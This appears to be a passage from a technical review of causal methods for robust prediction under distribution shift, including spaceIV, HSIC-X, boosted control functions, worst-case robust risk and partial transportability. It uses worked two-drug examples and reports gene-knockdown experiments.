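An example with three drugs better shows when sparsity helps. Suppose some hospitals raise the doses of drugs 1 and 2 by equal amounts, and others do the same with drugs 2 and 3. The training span then has two dimensions, and α can be any multiple of (1, −1, 1).

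| True coefficients | Sparsest coefficients that fit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | Correct |
| (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, −1) | Tie |
| (2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | Wrong |

Pfister and Peters give general conditions. For each input, write down the vector of total effects that the instruments have on it. They assume that

1. the vectors of the true causes of Y are linearly independent,
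2. the effect of the instruments on Y does not happen to lie in the span of another set of inputs, if that span differs from the span of the true causes and has no higher dimension,
3. no other set with the same number of inputs has the same span as the true causes.

The first two conditions guarantee that no vector that fits is sparser than β∗, and the third guarantees that no other vector that fits is equally sparse. The second row of the table violates the third condition. The last row violates the second condition, because the effects of drugs 1 and 3 add up to exactly the effect drug 2 would produce. Such a coincidence has probability zero if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution and no input is an effect of Y.

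Identification can require only as many instruments as there are true causes. In the confounded world, one instrument is enough because it moves drug 1 and not drug 2, but it would not help if drug 2 were the only cause. According to *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects* (2026), identifying every β∗ with at most s nonzero entries requires at least 2s instruments, because two such vectors can differ in 2s places.

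Pfister and Peters developed spaceIV to estimate β∗. It tries each input alone, then every pair, and so on, and stops at the first set size for which a test does not reject zero correlation between Z and the residual. They simulated 2,000 random models with 20 inputs, ten instruments and two true causes. All three conditions held in 1,867 of the models, and in those the median error approached zero as the sample grew to 1,600. The third condition failed in another 83, where even a method that knew the number of causes could choose the wrong pair.

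If no set of inputs within the user's size limit fits the data, spaceIV warns that the assumptions may be wrong. This check has limited power because, when the training shifts span k dimensions, some set of k inputs will almost always fit. The data can therefore rule out only a claim that fewer than k inputs matter. In the two-drug example, k is 1, so no warning would appear even if the causal world were real.

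A different problem arises when the inputs include effects of Y. If a symptom of Y responds to the instruments only through Y, predicting Y from the symptom alone leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the instruments. When Y has two causes, the sparsest solution therefore uses the symptom instead of the causes, even though the symptom has no effect on Y.

### Residuals independent of the instrument

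If an instrument Z affects Y only through the inputs and the noise in Y is additive, the residual of the causal function is independent of Z. This independence can identify causal functions that zero correlation cannot. Saengkyongam and colleagues use it to build an estimator in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*.

Suppose, as in one of their simulations, that

X = ZN₁ + H,  Y = −2X − 4H + N₂,

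where all the variables on the right other than X are independent standard Gaussians. Ordinary regression gives a slope of −4. Z changes the spread of X but not its mean, so the residual is uncorrelated with Z for every slope b. Its variance at a given Z, however, is

(b + 2)²Z² + (b + 6)² + 1,

which is constant only at the causal slope, b = −2. Independence can also determine more parameters than an instrument has values. A binary Z supplies at most two correlation equations, but it can identify nonlinear functions with more than two parameters.

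Their estimator, HSIC-X, minimizes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence. For each pair of observations, the criterion compares how similar the residuals are with how similar the values of the instrument Z are. With suitable measures of similarity, its population value is zero only if the residual and Z are independent. HSIC-X starts from the least-squares solution and improves it by gradient descent, so it works with neural networks as well as linear functions. If a test still rejects independence afterwards, HSIC-X restarts from random values. Adding a constant to the residual does not affect independence, so HSIC-X sets the intercept by requiring the residuals to average zero.

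In the two-drug example, where the hospitals differ only in the variance of the dose of drug 1, requiring the residual to be independent of the hospital label determines drug 1's coefficient, but requiring only zero correlation with the label does not. Neither condition determines drug 2's coefficient. The coefficient vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) both give residuals that are independent of the label, because the dose of drug 2 has the same distribution across hospitals. In general, when the shift is additive and independent of the noise, the independence condition does not rule out any α orthogonal to S.

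Prediction may still be possible. If every event with probability zero in training also has probability zero at test time, functions with independent residuals keep their training risk, as the earlier discussion of invariance implies. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the most accurate of these functions is worst-case optimal if, under one of the interventions, the inputs that Z affects are unconfounded given the other inputs and the support of X is unchanged.

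The data contradict the independence assumption if a test rejects it for every function in the class. But the test can also fail to reject a false assumption. Suppose that Y = X + ξ, where X and ξ are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Both have variance 1 in the first hospital. In the second, X has variance 5, and a better laboratory lowers the variance of ξ to 0.64. The residual of the true slope then depends on the hospital, but at slopes of 0.7 and 1.3 the residual has variance 1.09 in both hospitals, so it is independent of the hospital label. HSIC-X would choose one of these wrong slopes. The error could usually be detected if the average dose also changed or if there were a third hospital.

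### The boosted control function

The boosted control function of Gnecco and colleagues does not try to determine α. It relies on the test shifts staying in S and gives the same predictor whatever α is, even if f is nonlinear. In their model,

X = ΓZ + η,  Y = f(X) + ξ,

where Z is independent of both noise terms and the columns of the matrix Γ span S. Write X_⊥ for the part of X orthogonal to S. Z does not move this part, so X_⊥ = η_⊥ and its distribution is the same in every allowed environment. It may still carry information about ξ, and the boosted control function adds this information to f:

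f⋆(x) = f(x) + E[ξ | X_⊥ = x_⊥].

Its residual is ξ − E[ξ | η_⊥], which does not depend on Z, so f⋆ has the same risk under every allowed shift.

In the two-drug example, X_⊥ is the dose of drug 2. In the causal world, this dose carries no information about the noise, and f⋆ has coefficients (1, 1). In the confounded world, f has coefficients (1, 0), and each unit of drug 2 predicts one more unit of noise, so f⋆ again has coefficients (1, 1). Anchor regression also converges to these coefficients as γ grows.

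To find f⋆, we regress X on Z, which gives Γ and η, and then regress Y on X and η together. The second regression has the form

E[Y | X, η] = f(X) + h(η),

where h(η) = E[ξ | η] is called the control function. The data determine the sum but not always its two parts. In an example by Gnecco and colleagues, X₁ = Z + η₁ and X₂ = Z + η₂, and the sum is X₁ + η₁. Since X₁ − X₂ = η₁ − η₂, it also equals 2X₁ − X₂ + η₂, so f could be x₁ or 2x₁ − x₂. The final step is to replace h(η) by its expected value given X_⊥, here the difference X₁ − X₂. If η₁ and η₂ are independent Gaussians with equal variances, both versions lead to the same function, 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

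The data identify f⋆ exactly when the following condition holds: if a function of X and a function of η add up to zero with probability one, the function of X depends on X only through X_⊥. (If S is the whole space, the function of X must be constant.) Gnecco and colleagues give two sets of assumptions that are enough:

- Z is continuous, f and h are differentiable, and the support of (η, Z) has a convex interior and a boundary with probability zero.
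- Z is categorical, h is linear, and there are enough pairs of categories with overlapping input distributions for the differences between their average inputs to span S.

The earlier counterexample does not meet the overlap requirement. The misleading function g passed every invariance test because the input distributions for the two training values of Z, −1 and 1, did not overlap. Adding Z = 0 to the training data creates the overlap. Since the control function in that example is linear, the data then identify f⋆, which is the constant 0.

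Ignoring the confounding along S has a price when the environment does not change. The training risk of f⋆ exceeds the smallest possible training risk by

E[(E[h(η) | X_⊥] − E[h(η) | X])²].

If the dose of drug 1 contains a randomized part with variance 4, f⋆ has a risk of 1 and least squares has a risk of 0.95, a difference of 0.05. If the variance of that part rises to 99, the difference falls to 0.0025, because the dose is then only weakly related to severity.

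By the optimality theorem, f⋆ is worst-case optimal if the allowed shifts can bring this extra error arbitrarily close to zero and if functions in the class that agree on the training inputs also agree on the test inputs. The first condition holds if Z can be Gaussian with independent components and arbitrarily large variance, and either the noise terms are jointly Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix, or h is bounded and η has a density. If the test shifts are known to be mild, f⋆ is more conservative than necessary, though it still loses less accuracy than the causal function. In simulations with ten inputs and five exogenous variables, the error of f⋆ hardly changed as the shifts grew, and was lower than that of the true f.

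Training data can contradict parts of the model, such as its implication that the distribution of X_⊥ does not vary with Z. Training data cannot show that a future shift will stay in S, but unlabelled test inputs can reveal a shift outside S, as in the linear analysis.

### Synthetic environments from a single distribution

Apart from ordinary regression, all the methods for observed inputs discussed so far compare environments or use an exogenous variable. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) study the case of a single training distribution. They assume that Y = f(X) + ξ, where ξ is independent of the prediction f(X). Some inputs may be confounded or be effects of Y, as long as f does not use them and the independence holds.

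The mean squared error of f is then the same at every predicted value, which need not be true of other functions. For example, suppose a symptom equals Y plus measurement noise, where Y and the noise are both uniform on [−1, 1]. The best prediction of Y is half the symptom. Its mean squared error is 1/3 when the symptom is 0 but close to 0 when the symptom is near 2, because Y and the noise must then both be near 1.

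To detect such differences, Yang and colleagues reweight the training data according to the predictions of a candidate g. Keeping only the observations with g(X) ≤ s, for example, gives a synthetic environment for each threshold s. If the error is constant, these observations contribute to the total squared error in proportion to their number. The penalty T(g) is the average over s, drawn from the distribution of g(X), of

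(E[(Y − g(X))² 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − R(g) P(g(X) ≤ s))²,

where R(g) is the training risk and 1{g(X) ≤ s} equals 1 for the observations kept and 0 for the rest. The method minimizes R(g) + λT(g).

For any λ > 0, this objective equals the largest value, over a family of reweightings of the training data, of the risk minus a penalty for departing from equal weights. The penalty is inversely proportional to λ. When λ is large, some of the weights can be negative, and the objective is then only an upper bound for genuine distributions. More importantly, reweighting by a function of X never changes the distribution of Y given X, so the guarantee covers certain covariate shifts but not a new dosing policy under hidden confounding.

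As λ grows, the method selects the most accurate function whose error is constant. This is f only under the further assumption that every function with constant error makes predictions uncorrelated with ξ. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian and the class includes the least-squares predictor, the assumption fails whenever that predictor differs from f. The least-squares residual is independent of X, so its penalty is zero and the method returns least squares at every λ. In the reference hospital of the two-drug example, it returns (1.5, 1) in both worlds. The method can return the wrong function even when ξ is independent of f(X). For example, if β∗ = (1, 0) and only drug 2 is confounded, it returns (1, 1), which has a lower training risk than f.

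Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether a given function has constant error, but point out that the further assumption cannot be tested from a single distribution. When several environments are observed, they add the penalty to the DRIG objective. DRIG then protects against shifts in the directions seen in training, and the penalty protects against reweighting within each environment.

### Imperfect proxies for a hidden shift

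Hospitals can also differ in their patients rather than their dosing rules. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) assume that the distribution of a hidden variable U, such as the type of illness, differs between environments. They also assume that the inputs X, the outcome Y and a proxy W depend on U in the same way in every environment. The training data contain X, Y and W, and the target data contain X and W. Their "robust predictor" is the mean of Y given X in the target environment. It is the best predictor for that one test distribution, not a worst-case optimal predictor over a set of distributions.

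Earlier methods required the proxy to distinguish all values of U. Rahiminasab and colleagues instead group the values that produce the same proxy distribution. At given inputs, the proxy distribution in each environment is a mixture of the groups' distributions. Their rank condition requires the matrix of mixture weights from the training environments to have rank equal to the number of groups. The target's weights are then a linear combination of the training weights.

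Suppose a doctor's grading separates mild from severe illness among patients with the same inputs. In one hospital, half the patients are severely ill and the average marker is 2. In another, three quarters are severely ill and the average is 3. If every patient in the target is severely ill, its weights on mild and severe illness are twice the second hospital's minus the first's, so the predicted average is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4.

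This calculation assumes that severe illness has the same average outcome in all three hospitals. If it comes in two types that the doctor cannot tell apart, with averages of 4 and 8, and only the target has patients of the second type, the correct answer is 8, but the training data would look the same. Rahiminasab and colleagues rule this out by requiring that any differences in U that matter for the outcome appear as differences between the groups. They acknowledge that this requirement cannot be tested directly, because the groups are hidden. The rank condition is easier to check, since environments that mix the groups in different ways have linearly independent proxy distributions. They suggest an indirect warning sign, which is that more varied environments or better proxies raise this rank without improving prediction in the target. Their algorithm also uses a few labelled outcomes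 from the target, which would reveal the mistake in this example.

The approach does not resolve the two-drug example, where the patients stay the same but the hospital changes how it doses them. This changes the distribution of X given U, which the model assumes is fixed.

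## The best guarantee available without identification

If a user does not trust any of these assumptions, several models fit the training distributions equally well, each with its own optimal predictor. Kostin and colleagues therefore define a predictor's worst-case robust risk as its largest robust risk over all these models, and look for the predictor that minimizes it. The training distributions determine this set of models, so they also determine the worst-case robust risk of every predictor, even where they do not determine its robust risk. The minimizing predictor may be far from the best one for the true model, but no other predictor has a better guarantee.

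### Why the causal coefficients need a limit

In the linear model, the equivalent models have causal coefficients β^S + α, where β^S is the part of β∗ that the data determine and α is any vector orthogonal to the training span S. Write R₀(b) for the risk of a predictor b in the reference environment. This risk is observable, so it is the same in all the equivalent models. The robust risk of b in the model with vector α is

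R₀(b) + (β^S + α − b)ᵀM(β^S + α − b),

where M is the bound on the test shifts. If M includes a direction outside S, α can be as long as we like in that direction, so every predictor has an infinite worst-case robust risk. In the two-drug example, drug 2 could raise the marker by 1,000 units per dose, as long as confounding offset this effect in training. A small change in how doctors dose the drug would then cause enormous errors.

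Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the norm of β∗ is at most some number C. Because β^S and α are orthogonal, this limits the length of α to

C_ker = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²).

They also assume that M = γM_seen + γ′Π. The range of M_seen lies in S, and Π is the projection onto the unseen directions in which the test environment may shift. The numbers γ and γ′ set the strength of the seen and unseen shifts. Theorem 3.1 states that the worst-case robust risk of b is

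R₀(b) + γ(β^S − b)ᵀM_seen(β^S − b) + γ′(C_ker + ‖Πb‖)².

In their slides, Kostin and colleagues call these the reference risk, the invariance term and the non-identifiability term. The first two do not involve α. In each equivalent model, the unseen shifts add γ′‖Π(α − b)‖². This addition is largest when α lies in the range of Π, has length C_ker and points opposite to Πb.

The assumed form of M excludes shifts that mix seen and unseen directions, such as adding the same random amount to the doses of both drugs. A larger M that allows each dose to shift separately covers these shifts. The guarantee is then valid but also protects against shifts that cannot occur.

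### Strong and weak unseen shifts

Every predictor's worst-case robust risk grows linearly with γ′, with a slope of at least C_ker². A predictor that ignores the unseen directions has this minimum slope, because the inputs may have an effect of size C_ker there that it misses. Giving weight to those directions increases the slope, because the true effect may have the opposite sign.

Expanding the last term of the theorem shows why the best weight can be exactly zero:

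γ′C_ker² + 2γ′C_ker‖Πb‖ + γ′‖Πb‖².

Starting from zero, adding a little weight on the unseen directions that shift at test time raises the risk from shifts by 2γ′C_ker per unit of weight, and it lowers the reference risk at a rate that does not depend on γ′. Once γ′ is large enough, the increase exceeds the reduction, so the optimal predictor has Πb = 0. The best achievable risk then equals a constant plus γ′C_ker². The predictor still uses any direction that was unseen in training but will not shift at test time.

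To see this in the two-drug example, suppose the norm of β∗ is at most √2. The data give β^S = (1, 0), so C_ker = 1 and the effect of drug 2 is between −1 and 1. If only the dose of drug 2 shifts, a predictor (b₁, b₂) has the worst-case robust risk

0.75 + (b₁ − 1.5)² + (b₂ − 1)² + γ′(1 + |b₂|)².

The limit on β∗ allows the causal and confounded worlds, and also a reversed world in which drug 2 lowers the marker by one unit. The confounding in the reversed world is strong enough (Σ_ηξ = (0.5, 2), with σ² = 5) to produce the same training data. The table shows the robust risks for γ′ = 9.

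| Predictor | Causal world | Confounded world | Reversed world | Worst-case robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1), least squares | 0.75 | 9.75 | 36.75 | 36.75 |
| (1.5, 0.1) | 8.85 | 1.65 | 12.45 | 12.45 |
| (1.5, 0) | 10.75 | 1.75 | 10.75 | 10.75 |

For weaker shifts, using the dose of drug 2 lowers the worst-case robust risk. At γ′ = 0.25, this risk is 1.75 for least squares in the reference hospital, 2.0 with zero weight on drug 2, and 1.55 with the optimal weight of 0.6.

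In general, the optimal weight here is (1 − γ′)/(1 + γ′) for γ′ up to 1 and zero beyond that. Theorem 3.1 gives a threshold above which zero weight is certain to be optimal:

(1 + κ)‖Π(E[XY] − Σ_ηβ^S)‖ / C_ker.

Here E[XY] comes from the reference environment, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_η. In the example, this threshold is 2, twice the true threshold. Below it, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the best achievable risk and no formula for the predictor. But the objective is strongly convex, so a computer can find its unique minimum. Kostin and colleagues also prove that the estimated predictor converges to the true minimizer as the sample grows, if the estimates of β^S, M_seen and Π converge.

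### How far anchor regression is from the optimum

Anchor regression minimizes the first two terms of the worst-case robust risk and leaves out the third. By Corollary 3.2, if M_seen is the second moment of the anchor's shifts, the worst-case robust risk of anchor regression rises with slope (C_ker + ‖Πb‖)² as γ′ grows, where b is the anchor regression predictor. The same formula applies to least squares on the pooled data (γ = 1). Above the threshold, the lowest achievable worst-case robust risk rises with slope C_ker².

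In the two-drug example, anchor regression's weight of 1 on drug 2 gives a slope of 4, compared with 1 for the optimum. Take the earlier hospital that randomizes part of the dose of drug 1, and let the test shift have a second moment of up to 9 in each dose. The worst-case robust risks are:

- 37.0 for least squares, with coefficients (1.1, 1),
- 36.975 for anchor regression with the correct γ of 2.25, which gives (1.05, 1),
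- 10.975 for the optimal predictor, (1.05, 0).

Anchor regression's protection against shifts in drug 1 lowers the risk by only 0.025 here, because nearly all the risk comes from drug 2. Kostin and colleagues see this as one reason methods for robust prediction may do no better than ordinary training when test shifts are new. They prove similar results for DRIG and report tests on simulated and gene-expression data.

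When unseen shifts are very small (γ′ close to zero), the best achievable risk also rises with the steeper slope, so anchor regression is nearly optimal. It is optimal at every γ′ if it gives no weight to the unseen directions.

### Does the answer depend too much on C?

The data give a lower limit on C, ‖β^S‖, but no upper limit. Kostin and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, who must pick a value large enough to be confident that it covers the true coefficients. As with the variance penalty in the previous section, C has a clear meaning only if the inputs share a common scale.

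For strong shifts, C affects the guarantee much more than the predictor. At γ′ = 9, the optimal weight on drug 2 never exceeds 0.1 and is zero for every C_ker above 1/9. The guaranteed risk is then 1.75 + 9C_ker², which is 10.75 for C_ker = 1 and 37.75 for C_ker = 2. If the user assumes C_ker = 1 but drug 2 raises the marker by three units, the predictor's risk is 82.75. At γ′ = 0.25, however, the predictor depends heavily on C. Its weight on drug 2 falls from 0.8 at C_ker = 0 to zero at C_ker = 4.

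The form of the limit can matter even more than its size. Limiting the norm treats positive and negative effects alike, but a pharmacologist may know that drug 2 cannot lower the marker. A user may also find it easier to limit the variance of the outcome noise, which is 1 + (a − 1)² if drug 2 has effect a. The table compares three assumptions for γ′ = 9, all of which allow both the causal and the confounded world.

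| Assumption | Possible effects of drug 2 | Optimal weight on drug 2 | Worst-case robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of β∗ at most √2 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 10.75 |
| Drug 2 raises the marker by at most one unit | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Outcome noise variance at most 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 9.75 |

Under the last assumption, least squares is worst-case optimal. Ignoring the unseen directions is therefore the right response to strong shifts only if we have no reason to expect the effect to have one sign rather than the other.

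Another objection is that minimizing the largest risk is too pessimistic. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) considers a similar choice, where a doctor knows only a range for each treatment's benefit. A pessimist picks the treatment with the highest lower limit, and an optimist picks the one with the highest upper limit. The paper instead recommends minimizing the largest possible loss relative to the treatment that is actually best.

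In the linear model, this means minimizing the largest excess robust risk over the equivalent models. As α varies over a ball centred at zero, the optimal predictors are spread symmetrically around the one for α = 0. That predictor therefore minimizes the largest excess for every C, so the user does not need C to find it, although C still determines how large the excess can be. In the two-drug example with γ′ = 9, this predictor gives drug 2 a weight of 0.1. Its excess is at most 8.1, compared with 10 for zero weight and 32.4 for least squares. Its worst-case robust risk is 12.45, which is higher than the 10.75 for zero weight.

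Kostin and colleagues also suggest using the worst equivalent model to choose the next experiment. In the example, the worst models for least squares differ from the others in the effect of drug 2, so the most useful trial would vary that drug's dose.

### Bounds from a causal diagram

Users may know little about the strength of future shifts but quite a lot about causal relationships. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) start from a causal diagram, which shows which variables directly affect which others and which pairs share a hidden cause. For each training environment, the user marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ, in any way, from those in the test environment. All other mechanisms, including their noise distributions, are the same in both.

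They then look for an upper bound on a classifier's error rate in the test environment. The bound must hold for every set of causal models that agrees with the diagram, the marks and the training distributions. They call this problem partial transportability. "Transportability" is the established term for working out a quantity in a new environment from data collected elsewhere, and "partial" means the data determine only a bound.

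*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) extends the idea to the effects of actions. It requires the lower and upper bounds on a probability to span a range strictly narrower than 0 to 1, because bounds of 0 and 1 are always valid but uninformative.

### Canonical models

The set of compatible models is infinite, because the hidden variables can take any form. But if the observed variables have finitely many values, we can replace the hidden variables with a finite list of responses. Suppose a binary input X affects a binary label Y, and the two share a hidden cause. Each individual has one of two values of X and one of four rules for Y: always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. The probabilities of these eight combinations fully describe how the hidden variables affect X and Y, and this description is called a canonical model.

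Jalaldoust and colleagues use an example with two training environments. The test environment shares the mechanism for Y with the first and the mechanism for X with the second. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong in about 10% of cases in the first environment and 5% in the second. To find its worst error rate in the test environment, we choose eight probabilities for each of the three environments, subject to these constraints:

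- The probabilities for each training environment reproduce its observed frequencies of X and Y.
- The four rules for Y are as common in the test environment as in the first training environment.
- The two values of X are as common in the test environment as in the second training environment.

We then maximize the probability that Y equals X in the test environment. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software can solve the problem. By Theorem 1, the method extends to any number of discrete variables, and the maximum is a tight bound, meaning that no smaller number would be valid.

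The number of rules grows very fast. A binary label with ten binary causes already has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, so we cannot list them.

### The neural version

For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism by a neural network that takes the variable's direct causes and random noise as inputs. Variables with a common hidden cause share some of this noise. The networks for the training environments have to fit the training data, and networks share parameters across two environments when the mechanism is the same in both. The Neural-TR algorithm then adjusts the remaining parameters to maximize the classifier's error in the test environment. According to Theorem 2, the exact solution is again a tight bound in the limit of infinite data.

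Neural-TR first divides the variables into groups connected by hidden causes. If a whole group has the same mechanisms in a training environment as in the test environment, the algorithm estimates that group's behaviour directly from the training environment's data. It then searches only over the remaining groups.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version, which draws canonical models at random from those that fit the data and reports the upper end of the resulting error rates.

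### Causal Robust Optimization

Neural-TR evaluates a given classifier. To find the classifier with the best bound, Jalaldoust and colleagues use it as the opponent in an algorithm called Causal Robust Optimization:

1. Start with any classifier.
2. Use Neural-TR to find a possible test environment in which it does worst, and add data from that environment to a collection.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimize its largest error over all the environments in the collection.
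4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error in the newly found environment exceeds the largest error in the collection by less than a small tolerance δ.

With enough data, the final classifier's worst-case error is at most δ above the best possible (Theorem 3). Call the classifier with the lowest worst-case error the best classifier. Every environment in the collection is a possible test environment, so the best classifier's largest error over the collection is at most its worst-case error. The final classifier's largest error over the collection is no higher than the best classifier's, and the stopping rule ensures that the final classifier's worst-case error is at most δ above its largest error over the collection. For discrete variables, the algorithm always stops because it cannot keep finding distributions that all differ substantially from one another.

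### Experiments with partial transportability

One simulation has ten binary causes of a label Y. A further variable W shares a hidden cause with Y, and Z is a copy of Y in 90% of cases and of W in the rest. The mechanisms for W and the ten causes may change. A classifier that combines W with the causes is wrong at most 4% of the time in training, but about half the time in a test environment where W is pure noise. A classifier that uses only the causes is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. Predicting that Y equals Z is wrong at most 5% of the time in all three environments, and this is the rule that Causal Robust Optimization selected. The best guarantee here comes from Z, an effect of Y whose mechanism does not change, rather than from the causes of Y.

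A simulated medical example has a similar result. The task is to predict Alzheimer's disease in a hospital that provided no data, where the mechanism for blood pressure may differ from that in the training hospital. In the worst case, predictors based on blood pressure did no better than chance, whether or not they also used the patient's treatments, but a predictor based on a symptom of the disease did better.

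The third experiment uses a common benchmark in which images of handwritten digits are red or green. The label depends on whether the digit is at least five, and the colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. Only the mechanism for colour may change. The worst-case error of a classifier is then

Σ P(y) × (the larger of its error rates on red and green images with label y),

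where the sum runs over both labels. This follows because the test environment can give every image with a particular label the colour on which the classifier makes more mistakes.

| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% |
| Minimizing the largest error over the training environments | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Causal Robust Optimization | 25% |

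Causal Robust Optimization reached this result in three rounds. Its opponent first produced images whose colour almost determined the label, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. The opponent then produced images with the association reversed. Trained on both sets of images, the classifier learned to ignore colour and reached an error of about 25%, the theoretical optimum. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison with the other methods is uneven, because only their method receives the diagram, which shows that the colour mechanism may change.

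The reported worst-case errors in the simulations are less reliable, because a search for the maximum error can report too low a value if it stops early. In the simulation with ten causes, the reported worst-case error is 90% for the classifier that combines W with the causes and 5% for copying Z. But the mechanism for W may change so that W is always the opposite of the hidden cause, which makes the first classifier always wrong. If the distribution of the ten causes also changes so that Y almost always equals the hidden cause, copying Z is wrong in nearly 10% of cases.

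The gap is much larger in the example with one input and one label, where the reported worst-case error is 18%. In the first training environment, Y is 0 in 77% of cases, and in the second, X is 0 in 86%. Suppose X has no effect on Y, and the hidden cause produced the whole association between them. The test environment then has the same two percentages, but the constraints don't determine the joint distribution of X and Y. If X is 0 whenever Y is 0, then both are 0 in 77% of cases and both are 1 in 14%, so a classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong 91% of the time. For small problems like this one, it is safer to solve the linear program exactly.

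### Comparison with the linear theory

The two approaches appeared at about the same time and use the same principle, but require different knowledge. Kostin and colleagues describe their setting as more agnostic because it does not require knowing the structure of the causal model.

| | Linear theory | Partial transportability |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear, with shifts added to the inputs | Any mechanisms that agree with the diagram |
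| Knowledge of the test shift | Its possible directions and maximum strength | Which mechanisms may change |
| Further limit | Norm of β∗ | None, if the loss is bounded |
| Result | Formula for the worst-case robust risk and a convex problem for the predictor | Numerical bound and an iterative search for the classifier |

Partial transportability does not need a counterpart to C because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It also allows interventions that the linear theory excludes, such as a new dosing protocol that changes how doctors respond to a patient's hidden severity. But marking a mechanism does not limit how much it can change, so a hospital that slightly adjusts its dosing is treated the same as one that reverses its policy. The bound can therefore be very loose even when the real shift is mild. Jalaldoust and colleagues suggest that assumptions such as linear Gaussian mechanisms could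 make the method more efficient with many variables.

Relying on the diagram is also a strong assumption. Leaving out an arrow or a hidden cause rules out some of the equivalent models, just as the causal assumptions in the previous section do. If the omission is a mistake, the bound may be too low. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams are hard to specify for images and text, and propose extending the method to partially known diagrams.

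A few labelled examples from the test environment can replace some of this knowledge. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, build many candidate predictors from mechanisms learned in training and use the new examples to choose among them. They need no diagram for this, although their main results assume no hidden confounding. The method works well if a few of the learned mechanisms can be combined to predict the new label. If the label's mechanism may have changed arbitrarily, the training data do not help, and accuracy depends on the number of new examples.

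## Experiments with shifts absent from training

The worst-case robust risk measures how a predictor performs under the least favourable model that fits the training data. Real data come from one model, which may be much more favourable, so experiments are needed to test whether guarding against the worst one helps.

### Simulated shifts

Kostin and colleagues began with simulated data that satisfy every assumption of the linear theory. The data have 15 inputs and come from a reference training environment and six others, each with a random mean shift of length 1. They compared the worst-case robust predictor, which they define as the predictor with the smallest worst-case robust risk, with anchor regression and with least squares on the pooled data.

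When the test shifts grew but stayed in the span of the training shifts, the error of least squares rose linearly, while the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off. In a second simulation, the seen shifts had a fixed strength (γ = 40), and the test environment also shifted in two of the nine unseen directions, with strength γ′ between 0 and 2. All three errors rose linearly with γ′, but the error of the worst-case robust predictor rose much more slowly and stayed close to the theoretical minimum. This difference appeared even though the unseen shifts had a total second moment of at most 4, compared with about 34 for the seen shifts.

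Kostin and colleagues designed the simulation to be difficult by making the causal coefficients outside the training span point in the opposite direction to the bias that confounding causes in least squares. They also gave anchor regression the true γ, and the worst-case robust predictor the true γ′. The results therefore support the formulas, but they don't measure how often real data come from such an unfavourable model or how well the methods work when the user has to guess the shift strength.

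### Gene knockdowns

Kostin and colleagues ran a test on real data, using measurements of 622 genes in 162,751 single cells. In most of these cells, experimenters had used CRISPR interference to suppress one gene, which is called a knockdown. The other 10,691 cells served as the reference environment.

Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that were always active in the reference cells. Each gene in turn was the outcome, and the three genes most strongly correlated with it were the inputs. The training data consisted of the reference cells and 20 cells with a knockdown of one input. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had a knockdown of one of the other two inputs, and the rest had the same knockdown as in training. Each reported error is an average over 84 prediction problems, one for each combination of the 28 outcomes and their three possible training knockdowns.

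The comparison also included DRIG and invariant causal prediction (ICP). ICP tests whether each subset of the inputs has the same relationship with the outcome in all training environments. It then uses only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

Anchor regression and DRIG did best when all test cells came from the training knockdown. Once the test data included other knockdowns, both did worse than least squares. The worst-case robust predictor then did better than the other methods, and its lead grew with the share of cells from other knockdowns. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably.

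The mixed test sets add little separate evidence, because the mean squared error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on its parts. The results at 33% and 67% therefore follow, up to sampling error, from those at 0% and 100%. Anchor regression beat least squares on the training knockdown but lost to it when a third of the cells came from other knockdowns, so its disadvantage on the other knockdowns must have been more than about twice its advantage on the training knockdown.

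These percentages are also only a proxy for how far the inputs shift in directions outside the training span, because they measure how many cells had a different gene suppressed. Suppressing one gene can change the activity of others, so two knockdowns may shift the inputs in partly the same direction.

The measure of shift strength is indirect too. To create weaker shifts, Kostin and colleagues kept only the knockdown cells in which the suppressed gene was closest to its average level in the reference cells. This brings the gene's average level closer to the reference but also narrows its spread. Under hidden confounding, selecting cells by the value of an input can change how the input noise relates to the outcome noise, whereas the additive shifts in the theory leave that relationship unchanged.

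### Choosing the strength of protection

The three methods with a strength setting all used γ = 50 in the gene experiment, but γ does not mean the same thing in each. Anchor regression multiplies the observed variation between environments by γ, and the training knockdown supplied only 20 of 10,711 cells. If anchor regression weights environments by their number of cells, as its standard form does, γ = 50 protects against shifts with a second moment of only about 9% of the squared mean shift in the training knockdown.

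For the worst-case robust predictor, Kostin and colleagues used the identity matrix in place of the observed shifts, so γ = 50 allows a second moment of 50 in a direction regardless of how much that direction varied in training. They also set C_ker, the limit on the undetermined part of the causal coefficients, to 1. Such strong protection probably leaves little weight on the unseen directions, which would explain why the error hardly changed with the strength of the shift. Some of the advantage over anchor regression may therefore come from stronger protection in general rather than from distinguishing seen from unseen directions. A comparison with ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero, would help separate these explanations.

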